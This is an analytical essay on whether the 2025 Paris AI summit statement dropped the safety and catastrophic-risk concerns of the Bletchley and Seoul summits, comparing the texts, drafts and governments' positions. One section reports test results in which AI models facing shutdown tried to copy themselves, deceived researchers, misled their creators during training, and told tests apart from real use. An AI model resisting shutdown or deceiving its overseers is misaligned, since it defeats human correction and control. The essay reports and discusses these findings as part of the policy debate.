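# Did the 2025 Paris AI summit declaration abandon safety and catastrophic risk?

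## What was signed in Paris, and what do critics say it abandoned?

In February 2025, about 60 states, including China, India and France, signed the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The press often calls this short, non-binding text a declaration. The summit was the third in an international series on AI. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union stated that the most advanced AI could do "catastrophic" harm. The United States and the United Kingdom agreed to that Bletchley Declaration but declined to sign the Paris statement. Critics soon said that the Paris summit had abandoned the concern with catastrophic risk, and some said that it had abandoned AI safety altogether.

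The critics are right that the Paris statement contains nothing about catastrophic risk, but the wider accusation that it abandoned safety is too strong. The signatories named safety as an aim, though they attached no measures to it. They praised the earlier summits and did not withdraw from anything agreed there. However, they did not mention some work on severe AI risks that governments at the 2024 Seoul summit had hoped to have ready for Paris. Whether they gave up their earlier commitments depends on what they did afterwards.

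### Bletchley, Seoul, Paris

The British government convened the Bletchley summit to plan for the safe development of the most capable AI systems, according to its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Laura Caroli's *France’s AI Action Summit*, a briefing for the Washington think tank CSIS, puts attendance at no more than 100 people from 30 countries. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the summit aimed to strengthen the science of AI risks, give companies a place to present their safety plans, and build cooperation on dangers that cross borders. The scientific work led to the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of general-purpose AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit.

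At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises to publish and follow plans for managing severe risks. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, 27 countries and the EU promised to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe if nobody mitigated them. They hoped to develop proposals before the summit in France.

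France and India co-chaired the summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. The French organisers had renamed it the AI Action Summit. Caroli counts more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, and lists innovation, investment, culture, the environment and access to AI as the main themes. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. The next summit in the series was held in New Delhi in February 2026.

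The declarations governments sign at these summits are political texts that create no legal duties and that no court or inspector enforces. Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek* cited a Reuters report from before the Paris summit that the organisers wanted the US and China to sign a "non-binding communiqué". The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all member states approved the Paris statement on 6 February as an "NBI" (non-binding instrument). Italy voted in favour but reserved its position on the one new institution in the text, a platform for "public interest" AI, because it had too few details about the platform.

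The Bletchley Declaration was also non-binding, so no government could break it as it could break a treaty. A government could abandon it in two ways: it could stop repeating what it had said there, or stop doing the work it had agreed to do. It may well do one without the other.

### What the critics wanted to see in the text

Three terms recur in the dispute. The first, "frontier AI", means highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of their day, so a frontier model of 2023 no longer counts as one a few years later. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) also includes narrower systems with comparably dangerous abilities.

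"Catastrophic risk" is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale. People might cause such harm deliberately, for instance by using a model to help build a biological weapon or attack computer networks. It might also happen unintentionally through "loss of control", in which AI systems act against human intent and people cannot correct or stop them. The governments at Bletchley meant to include both kinds, since they wrote of harm "either deliberate or unintentional".

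Many people in this debate speak instead of "existential risk", a narrower term that covers only outcomes that threaten humanity's survival or its future as a whole. A terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen could be a catastrophe without being nearly that severe. Someone can therefore dismiss talk of extinction and still want governments to test whether models can help with bioweapons, and at least one defender of the Paris summit holds this view.

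### Who signed

The number of signatories varies by list. The version that the AI Action Summit gave to the press through the Élysée on 11 February numbers the states up to 58, but it lists Estonia twice, so there are 57, the same figure as in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*. It also includes the UN, the OECD and several private bodies, among them the company Hugging Face. The list on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) drops the second Estonia and the private bodies and adds Cambodia, which makes 58 states, including the Vatican, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. A later printed version on the Icelandic government's website has 61 states and the same two bodies. Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gave this longer count on 13 February, two days after the summit.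 The "60 countries" in many news reports is a reasonable approximation.

Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 22 are on the Canadian list and 21 are on the Icelandic one, which does not include the United Arab Emirates. Six are on neither list: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye.

The British and American governments refused to sign, as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported, with the British citing gaps on global governance and national security. There is less evidence about the other four governments whose names are absent. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that "multiple other countries" from the Bletchley process had refused by the end of the second day, but he names none of them. A missing name does not prove a refusal, because a government may have sent nobody with authority to sign or may not yet have decided.

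The word "abandoned" could apply to the states that signed both declarations. China, France, Germany, India, Japan and 17 other countries agreed to a text about catastrophic harm in 2023 and then signed one that didn't mention it. New Zealand did the same, though it joined the Bletchley Declaration only in October 2024. But 35 of the 58 states on the Canadian list had never joined the Bletchley Declaration in their own name. The EU had joined for 21 of them, while the other 14, including Norway, South Africa and Thailand, had made no commitment under that declaration.

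### The leaked draft and its critics

The criticism began before anyone had signed the declaration. In the week before the summit, *Leaked*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reproduced a draft dated 30 January and reported the first reactions. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called the draft "a wasted opportunity" to build on Bletchley and Seoul and "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, found nothing concrete in it on research or on government testing of AI systems, only "platitudes". He also thought that signing such a text would not serve the new American administration, and that if it declined, Britain should strongly consider declining too.

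Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used the harshest words, calling the draft's failure to address catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. After the summit, he complained that the only thing on offer for achieving safety was an open and inclusive process, which he called "completely meaningless", as Carroll (2025) reported on 12 February in *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement*. This later complaint presupposes that the declaration mentioned safety, though in words he considered empty.

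Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, also objected to the draft first. On Monday 10 February he posted that it seemed "optimized to antagonize" both Washington and London, and that it ignored the consensus governments had reached at Bletchley on the risks of smarter-than-human AI. Robert Wright quotes the post in a newsletter essay that appears in (Roughly) Daily's *Look before you ere you leap*. Tegmark slightly overstated the Bletchley text, which covers powerful frontier models and "issues of control" but does not mention AI smarter than humans. After the summit he told Davies, in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, that the
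 finished declaration's "appeasing words that lack substance" were a step backwards and had led countries not to sign.

The criticisms that Miotti, Bradley, Russell and Tegmark made of the leaked draft also apply to the final statement, because the text hardly changed. Transformer called the final version "identical" to the draft, which is nearly true. The organisers numbered the paragraphs, filled in the number of countries and added three footnotes. A version of 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), differs in one sentence, on mapping AI governance, which has no bearing on catastrophic risk.

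The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, went further in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. He called the statement "a betrayal of the previous two summits" and complained that it didn't mention transparency or previous commitments. That complaint is wrong, since the signatories promised to continue work on transparency and took note of the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. The word "abandoned" appears in a photo caption to Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary for RUSI, a British security think tank, which says that the summit, rather than the declaration, abandoned a "sense of caution".

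Other critics raised objections that don't depend on believing in AI catastrophe. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the text did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms", by which he meant harms researchers were already seeing as AI use spread. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* that the declaration failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits and gave nobody the tools to hold companies accountable.

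Some people welcomed the omission of extreme risks that critics deplored, which makes the omission harder to dispute. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas saw "a welcome shift away" from safety rhetoric focused on existential threats. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) was glad that the summit had largely ignored "far-fetched" fears of extinction. Yet he wanted governments to keep testing whether models could help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks, which are possible catastrophic risks in the Bletchley sense. Semafor still called the text a safety declaration in its headline on the day of the signing, *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025).

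### What Amodei called a missed opportunity

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and did not want the next one to repeat it. He does not mention the declaration in the statement that Anthropic published, although he is often listed among its critics, as in Davies's article on experts' reactions to the declaration. Caroli correctly reports that his criticism was of the summit. Bengio also said that "the Summit" had missed its opportunity.

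Amodei asked for more attention to geopolitics, safety and economic disruption. He said democracies must lead in AI, and governments should look harder at the supply of chips and chip-making equipment, so that authoritarian states cannot use AI for military dominance. On safety, he named security risks ranging from terrorists' use of AI for weapons of mass destruction to the "autonomous risks" of powerful systems. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure the dangers, with outside evaluators taking part. He also asked governments to monitor AI's effects on work and eventually to see that everyone shares in the economic gains.

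His remarks fairly support the view that the summit paid too little attention to catastrophic risk, because he mentions both misuse and loss of control, but they are not evidence about the wording of the Paris statement. His opening demand, that one group of countries stay ahead of another, is also far from what Miotti or Tegmark found missing from the draft.

### Three charges

Critics have combined accusations that require different evidence. The narrowest is that the Paris statement omits catastrophic risk. Tegmark's post and Russell's first remark are examples of this accusation, which anyone can check by reading the statement.

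A broader charge is that the statement omits safety altogether. Caroli comes close to saying this when she writes that the concept "seems to have disappeared from the official summit documents". Wright, a critic of the summit's direction, noticed that the statement does include a call for safety, with "no elaboration". Whether the charge is fair depends largely on whether a bare mention counts, and so on how the Paris wording compares with what governments wrote at Bletchley and Seoul.

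The most serious charge is that governments gave up their earlier commitments. Mowshowitz implied this with the word "betrayal", and Transformer wrote that the Paris summit had ignored the promises of Bletchley and Seoul "entirely". The missing thresholds are evidence for this, because governments had named the Paris summit as the occasion for them. What the declaration omits is weaker evidence about their other commitments, because what governments do can differ from what they sign. A government can leave a subject out of a joint text to please another delegation and still pay its scientists to test models, or sign a statement on catastrophic risk and fund nothing.

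## How does the Paris text compare with Bletchley and Seoul?

The Bletchley Declaration is the only one of the three texts that contains the word "catastrophic". The ministers at Seoul described the same kinds of danger in more detail and called them "severe". The Paris signatories used neither word and described no danger on that scale, so the narrowest of the critics' three charges is correct. Judging the other two requires a closer reading of the texts.

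| | Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Seoul Ministerial Statement (May 2024) | Paris statement (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms named | Misuse, loss of control, deceptive content, bias | Help for non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | Risks to "information integrity"; also, without the word "risk", inequality, digital divides and market concentration |
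| Domains named | Cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation | Chemical and biological weapons | Information, energy, jobs |
| Who is responsible | Everyone, but frontier developers above all | Developers; governments also accept a role in setting frameworks for managing risks | Nobody in particular |
| Testing and evaluation | Developers test their systems; governments build testing tools and expertise | Outside evaluations; safety institutes share datasets and guidelines | Nothing on testing models for danger; "audit" is one of many project areas for the public interest platform |
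| Next steps | Joint research, national policies, a meeting in 2024 | Proposals on risk thresholds before the French summit; more scientific reports | A UN dialogue and scientific panel, observatories on energy and jobs, work on transparency |

### The frontier paragraph at Bletchley

Critics fault the Paris statement for leaving out the warnings in the fourth paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration. There, after defining frontier AI, the governments named two sources of "substantial risks": "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means that a system does what the people who build and use it want. The governments were worried partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their abilities hard to predict. They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the chance that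 frontier systems would worsen problems such as disinformation. The best-known sentence comes next: "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm".

This language is cautious. The governments gave no probability or date, and they concluded that a better understanding of the risks was "especially urgent" without saying that anyone should stop building the models. MacCarthy connects the paragraph with the fears of human extinction in two open letters of 2023, but the words "existential" and "extinction" appear nowhere in the copy that the UK government publishes.

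The Bletchley Declaration says frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". It also encourages companies to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous abilities.

The countries at Bletchley set themselves a two-part agenda. Together they would identify the safety risks they all worried about and build a shared scientific understanding of them, and each country would develop its own "risk-based policies", with evaluation metrics, testing tools and expertise inside government. They also resolved to support an international research network on frontier AI safety. All of this commits them to study, coordinate and meet again, but nobody at Bletchley promised to restrict a model.

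The rest of the Bletchley Declaration has much in common with the Paris statement. It covers human rights, bias, privacy, the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, the digital divide and help for developing countries, and it recommends a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. Since the 2023 declaration included these topics alongside the frontier paragraph, the Paris organisers did not have to drop that paragraph to make room for inclusion and development.

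### The task that Seoul set for Paris

In their declaration, leaders at the Seoul summit called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). The detail on severe risks is in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024), which ministers agreed on 22 May. Seven of the thirteen paragraphs in that statement's three thematic sections are about innovation and inclusivity, although MacCarthy writes that Seoul dealt with safety "to the exclusion of almost all other AI concerns".

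The main new idea was the threshold for severe risk. To set one, governments and companies have to decide which abilities matter and how to measure them in a particular model. The ministers gave two examples of what might qualify. The first was a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The second was a model able, or inclined, to evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. This second example describes loss of control far more concretely than Bletchley's "issues of control" did.

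The ministers planned to identify thresholds with companies, academics and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. This heavily hedged promise did not commit them to finishing the proposals, or the Paris summit to adopting them. The British co-hosts made it sound firmer in the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, where the technology secretary Michelle Donelan said that countries "will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

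The same ministers planned for their AI safety institutes to share evaluation datasets and agree on guidelines for safety testing. They also looked forward to the final version of what became the International AI Safety Report, which they expected before the French summit.

China took part in the ministers' discussions but did not join this agreement. It is not on the British list of signatories, and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) also records that it attended but was not part of the agreements. China therefore made no promise on thresholds that it could later drop. The 21 of the 27 Seoul signatories that appear on the Prime Minister of Canada's list for Paris do have something to explain, as does the EU. They had named the French summit as the date for their proposals, but the statement they signed there does not mention thresholds.

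### Where safety appears in the Paris statement

The Paris statement does mention safety, contrary to the charge that it leaves the subject out altogether. The word "safe" appears twice, both times in the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", which the Seoul ministers had used five times. The signatories first write that the summit's open and inclusive approach will enable AI to have these qualities, among others, and then make "ensuring" them one of six priorities. Under the words "To deliver on these priorities", they list three actions: the public interest platform, the work on AI and energy, and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. None of these is about making models safe, though the platform is meant to support a "trustworthy AI ecosystem" and could fund audit projects.

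In paragraph 4 of the Paris declaration, "questions of safety" come first in a long list of subjects for "a global reflection", ahead of sustainable development, innovation, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. The signatories don't say which safety questions they mean.

Paragraph 5 is the only one mainly about safety, and its opening is stronger than critics usually acknowledge. The signatories write that the economic and social benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". The capital letters make the meaning slightly unclear, because online platforms use the same phrase for their work against abuse and harmful content. But the next sentence is clearly about AI safety in the sense used at the earlier summits. The signatories "commend" Bletchley and Seoul as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety", and they "note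 the voluntary commitments launched there".

The Paris declaration's verb for the earlier commitments, "note", is cool but not hostile. A commentary on eTrade for all, a website on digital trade and development, says approvingly that the verb "falls just short of ignoring" the commitments. Drafting advice from UNITAR, the UN's training institute, says that taking note of a report may be neutral, while taking note of one paragraph in it may convey disagreement. The earlier summit texts are a better guide. At Bletchley, governments used "note" for the danger of deceptive content, which they took seriously. At Seoul, ministers used it for the interim scientific report and said they looked forward to the final version. Still, the Paris drafters used a warmer verb for the summits themselves in the same sentence, and did not extend it to the commitments.

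The "voluntary commitments" are most likely the companies' promises, mainly the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. If so, the Paris signatories noted those promises but did not mention what governments had planned to do themselves.

The paragraph ends with the statement's only use of the word "risks": the signatories "will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", or roughly whether people can rely on the information that reaches them. Bletchley had partly addressed this under disinformation. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders welcomed the reference but warned in *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* that governments had not committed to any concrete measures.

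A footnote in the version that the AI Action Summit gave to the press limits the statement to civil uses of AI. This explains why the statement doesn't mention military systems, but not why it doesn't mention catastrophic risk, since a terrorist misusing a commercial model, or a company losing control of one, is not a military matter.

Torchio (2025), an analyst at the European Policy Centre in Brussels, concluded in *The Paris Summit* that there were "no substantial commitments to AI safety", even though the International AI Safety Report had just come out. The signatories did not mention the report in the declaration, but they reaffirmed their support for a separate scientific panel on AI that the UN was to set up.

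### Counting the words

Word counts also show the contrast. The figures below cover the body of each text. They include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based" but exclude titles, section headings, footnotes and lists of signatories.

| Word | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| risk | 18 | 22 | 1 |
| safety | 12 | 20 | 4 |
| frontier | 8 | 13 | 0 |
| catastrophic | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| innovation | 2 | 7 | 3 |

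The Paris statement's shorter length explains only a small part of why it uses the word "risk" less than the Bletchley Declaration. The Paris statement is 799 words long, according to the Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*. The Bletchley Declaration has a little over 1,100 words, and the Seoul text is about twice as long as the Paris one. If the Paris statement used "risk" at the same rate as the Bletchley Declaration, the word would appear about 13 times.

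The last row shows that "innovation" appears less than half as often in the Paris statement as at Seoul, and it also appears less often than "safety" in the Paris text. This contradicts a common account of the summit, found in the eTrade for all commentary, that the vocabulary moved from "safety" and "risk" to "innovation", "governance" and "the public good". The commentary has more support on "governance", which appears five times. MacCarthy also calls innovation "the priority" of the Paris text, but it is one of six priorities, and the same line asks governments to avoid market concentration. Speeches and investment announcements in Paris focused heavily on innovation, while the statement is mostly about access, cooperation and sustainability.

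These word counts are crude. The Seoul count for "safety" includes a reference to social safety nets, and one of the four uses in Paris is just the name of the Bletchley summit. Counts also don't distinguish promises from polite mentions. The Seoul ministers never used the word "catastrophic", yet they wrote the most specific account of catastrophic risk in any of the three texts. Searching for that word alone would wrongly group Seoul with Paris.

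### What disappeared during the drafting

The French plan seems never to have included catastrophic risk. In a note to the Council of the European Union dated 26 November 2024, France listed the "legitimate risks and concerns" that AI raised: misinformation, discrimination, citizens' rights, malicious use, lack of transparency and the digital divide. "Malicious use" could include bioweapons, but nothing in the note suggests that it does, and loss of control is not on the list.

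Early drafts of the Paris statement contained some follow-up to the safety work of Bletchley and Seoul. Frank Hersey, a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, saw a draft in December 2024 that included plans for a new global forum on AI governance, to which the international network of AI safety institutes would contribute (Hersey, 2024, *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit*). After the summit, he compared an early draft with the final text in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025). The early draft committed governments to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments, but in the final version governments only "note" them. The final version also omitted the network of safety institutes.

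The loss of the monitoring clause mattered because the companies' safety plans were due before the French summit, and someone needed to check whether they appeared. Governments could have taken on that job without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe was.

The clause was gone by 30 January. Paragraph 5 has the same wording in the draft of that date, which Transformer published, as in the AI Action Summit text that EU governments received on 7 February and in the final statement.

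The European Commission showed EU governments drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and submitted a final version on 4 February, revised to reflect their feedback, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That note does not record which government asked for which change. The sentence on mapping AI governance appears only in the 7 February version. In the January draft and the final text, governments instead "take notes" of discussions in other international bodies.

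On 4 February, Hersey (2025) reported in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* that the drafters had again lowered their ambitions on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance. This counts against the idea that they singled out safety for removal. They seem to have been cutting back any provision that might bind a government to act, such as the monitoring clause.

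### Is leaving something out the same as abandoning it?

The signatories of the Paris statement did not repudiate the earlier commitments. They did not withdraw from the Bletchley agenda or call its concerns mistaken, and it would be odd to commend a summit as "essential" while disowning what governments agreed there. The Bletchley and Seoul texts have no expiry date and do not lapse if a later summit fails to repeat them.

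Omitting a risk from a declaration is a weaker act than abandoning concern about it, and can be innocent. The Seoul ministerial statement, which critics of the Paris text hold up as a model, did not mention cybersecurity or disinformation. Those were two of the three dangers that the Bletchley declaration had singled out in its paragraph on frontier AI six months earlier. If every omission were an abandonment, the Seoul ministers would have abandoned both concerns.

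But the omission of the thresholds is much harder to excuse. Proposals for them were due by the Paris summit, and the declaration does not mention them. Leaving them out did not cancel the work, but readers would still want to know what had happened to it, and would suspect that the signatories no longer cared very much. The signatories could have welcomed some proposals, set a new date or admitted that the work was late, and any of these would have taken one sentence.

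The omission of the monitoring clause was also deliberate, because the drafters had the wording and removed it. Together, the two omissions justify saying that the signatories downgraded the earlier work, but they do not show that governments abandoned it. The Seoul proposals were due before the summit, so officials or safety institutes could have produced them elsewhere. The wording of the Paris statement does not show whether they did.

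## Why was catastrophic risk left out, and why did the US and UK not sign?

The French organisers left catastrophic risk out because they saw no evidence that AI could escape human control and wanted a summit about its practical uses. This explains why safety stopped being the main subject, but not why the Paris statement omits AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, which even some defenders of the summit take seriously. Britain and the United States both refused to sign. Britain complained partly about security, and the United States never gave a formal reason. The statement was not a safety agreement, so refusing to sign it did not mean rejecting one.

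### The organisers' reasons

France's doubts about catastrophic risk predated Donald Trump's return to office, so his administration cannot have been the original cause of its omission. In July 2024, Pouget wrote in *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that France had already given loss of control a low priority and that its national AI commission had called existential risk hypothetical. Anne Bouverot, who co-chaired that commission, became President Macron's special envoy on AI and led the preparations for the summit.

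In an interview shortly before the summit, Bouverot said the organisers were "broadening the conversation, compared to Bletchley Park". Safety became one of five themes, alongside public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. Unlike Bletchley's agenda, the Paris agenda did not mention the risk of an AI system escaping human control. "There's no evidence of that risk today," Bouverot said.

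Bouverot also saw little need for new promises from companies, which had already made "quite a lot of commitments". She wanted to make these compatible with each other and with regulation. But those promises give governments more reason to check what companies do. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, warned before the summit that "commitments without follow-ups might just be empty words". By then the drafters had removed the clause on monitoring, and according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, the summit programme left out any follow-up from the companies that had promised safety plans.

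France had commercial reasons too. On 5 February Bouverot told members of parliament that the summit had a clear economic aim, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI, as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025) records. She did not mention safety in her opening remarks. The French government and Mistral, the country's leading AI company, had both lobbied for softer rules in the EU's AI Act. Miotti thought the hosts were turning the summit into "a French industry fair", and Russell read the downgrading of safety as a way of saying "we want to charge ahead". They may well be right, but the hosts could also have sincerely doubted that AI would escape control.

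### What Bouverot called science fiction

Transformer reported that Bouverot had dismissed existential risks as "science fiction", but her recorded words are less direct. In the interview, she said "There was a bit of a science fiction moment", describing the mood of late 2023, when ChatGPT was still a novelty and governments met at Bletchley. She told the members of parliament that the more people understand and try AI, the more they see it as a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks, not as science fiction. At the opening ceremony on 10 February, according to China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025), she said it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world".

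She did not name existential risk or loss of control in these remarks, but few listeners can have missed what she meant, especially in a hall with banners that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Transformer's version is a fair paraphrase but shouldn't be treated as a quotation.

In an article published the same month, Bouverot (2025) herself listed "a loss of control" first among the concerns AI raises. She may have meant only that societies could lose control of a new technology, since she wrote that any major technological revolution raises such concerns.

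### Was there really no evidence?

By February 2025 there was at least some evidence for catastrophic risk. In December 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research had placed leading models in a fictional scenario where they faced shutdown. Some of them, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude, tried and failed to copy themselves to a new server. When the researchers asked why, the models sometimes gave deceptive answers. That same month, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research showed a version of Claude strategically misleading its creators during training.

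Russell said researchers had been writing about exactly these things for ten years. Bengio saw signs of "emergent self-preservation goals", which bear directly on loss of control. Both men were describing behaviour in staged tests, and someone could accept every result and still think the danger remote. If Bouverot meant that no AI system had escaped or was about to, she was right. But the experiments were evidence that models could deceive people and try to avoid shutdown, abilities that would make a more capable system dangerous.

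Later evidence has strengthened Bengio's case. During 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, also found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes dangerous behaviour harder to catch before release.

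Bouverot's other scientific argument was that the organisers wanted to work from "whatever level of consensus is reached". Bengio presented the first International AI Safety Report in Paris as scientists gathered for the summit (Hürriyet Daily News, *International report warns against loss of control over AI*). He agreed that experts differ widely on how likely loss of control is, but for harms this severe he invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should take preventive measures even before scientists agree. UN declarations on the environment are based on the same principle.

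The governments at Bletchley had written only that there was "potential for" catastrophic harm, and it was reasonable to sign that even if scientists could not agree on a probability. Precaution can be a poor guide because it does not tell governments how much to spend on a danger that may never arrive, but that is a much stronger objection to a ban or an expensive programme than to a sentence in a non-binding text.

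### Had catastrophic risk crowded out everything else?

A better defence of the French choice is that governments have limited attention and had given too much of it to distant dangers. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, made the point in London on the opening day of the Bletchley summit. If a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health care plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" Margaret Mitchell, chief AI ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said that worry about existential risk had "drowned out" other concerns and gave policymakers little they could act on now.

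In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green argue that the Paris signatories took up concerns that many countries share, including human rights, sustainability and the future of work. They add that calls for regulation in the name of safety often come from large technology companies, which would benefit if the rules kept new competitors out. The commentary on eTrade for all praises the attention to jobs, consumer protection and market concentration, and the promise to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), who took part in the summit, wrote that the chance to discuss what people want from the technology was "like a breath of fresh air".

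This is a good argument for a broader summit. Most of the states that signed in Paris had not joined the Bletchley Declaration individually, and many probably had more to gain from talks about access and jobs than from another discussion of frontier models they don't build or test.

That argument is weaker as a reason to drop catastrophic risk completely. Bengio said he "completely" embraced the French effort to spread AI's benefits and saw no need to choose between that and work on extreme risks. Alondra Nelson, a scholar at the Institute for Advanced Study, told guests at the Élysée on the first evening of the summit that the supposed trade-off between safety and progress was a "false choice". She pointed out in *Three Fallacies* (Nelson, 2025) that aviation rules had given the world safer aircraft. Anderljung suggested joining the two agendas by having countries that receive help with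 AI promise to follow good safety practices in return.

MacCarthy has a different complaint about crowding out. He thinks fears of extinction distracted governments from the misuse risks he wants them to keep testing for. If he is right, we would expect the Paris signatories to have kept Bletchley's warnings about misuse and cut only the part about control, but they cut both. MacCarthy nevertheless sees in Paris "a refocus on assessing and mitigating genuine AI risks". His best example is Britain's testing institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute after the summit, but Britain had refused to sign the declaration.

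### Why Britain refused

Tegmark thought that the declaration's lack of substance had put countries off signing, which fits Britain in part. Semafor's headline about a "safety declaration" suggests the opposite, that the US and UK objected to safety, but this fits neither country.

A Downing Street spokesman said the UK did not sign because the declaration did not give "enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal well enough with "harder questions around national security" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, 2025). He added that Britain had always seen the need to ensure that safety was "baked into AI from the outset". A government source told The Guardian that the text wasn't strong enough on security.

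So the British did want more on at least one kind of danger. But their first complaint was about governance, and none of these statements mentions catastrophic risk, loss of control or the missing thresholds. "National security" probably included some catastrophic risks. When the government renamed its institute, it spoke of "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples included chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, which are the misuse risks raised at Bletchley, but not loss of control.

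Unnamed sources gave the press other explanations, which are hard to reconcile. In the news report *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a person close to the British government calls the wording "too restrictive". That complaint is odd because the text was non-binding and officials also found it too weak. PYMNTS, drawing on Reuters, cites a British source who was concerned about specific language that the UK could not amend.

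A spokesman said at the time that the UK "agreed with much" of the statement, according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. Five months later Baroness Twycross, the minister for gambling and heritage, repeated this in a letter to a member of the House of Lords who had asked about the refusal. Twycross (2025) gave the same two reasons as Downing Street, in almost the same words, and did not explain them further. She did point out that Britain had signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity, so sustainability as such is unlikely to have been the obstacle for London.

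Many people suspected that Britain was following Washington. The government denied it. A spokesman told reporters, "This isn't about the US," and Downing Street told The Guardian it was "not aware of the US reasons or position". Tasioulas and colleagues nonetheless attributed the refusal to strategic alignment with the US and an existing British preference for less cautious regulation than the EU's. The Times article *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* reported that Downing Street "appears to have sided with Washington". In Computer Weekly, Jeni Tennison, who runs the data rights group Connected by Data, said she could not tell whether the UK disliked a particular part of the text or wanted to please Trump and American investors.

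A Labour MP told The Guardian that Britain had "little strategic room but to be downstream of US", because American companies might otherwise stop giving the AI Safety Institute access to their latest models. If that was the motive, Britain stayed out of the Paris statement partly to protect its own safety testing. All of this is inference from British interests and the timing. It is also compatible with the official account, since Britain could have disliked the text and been relieved that the US disliked it too.

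### Why the United States refused

Reuters reported on the day that the American government did not immediately explain why it had not signed, and the Law Gazette later wrote that the government had "declined to set out its reasons". Journalists turned instead to the speech Vice President JD Vance gave at the summit on 11 February. For example, Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, explains the US refusal with quotations from Vance.

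Vance never mentioned the Paris statement in his summit speech, so the speech doesn't directly explain why the US refused to sign. According to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he opened by saying his subject was AI opportunity, not safety, the word the British had put in the name of the Bletchley summit. He said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the company. Near the end he softened this a little, saying it didn't mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but that "focus matters".

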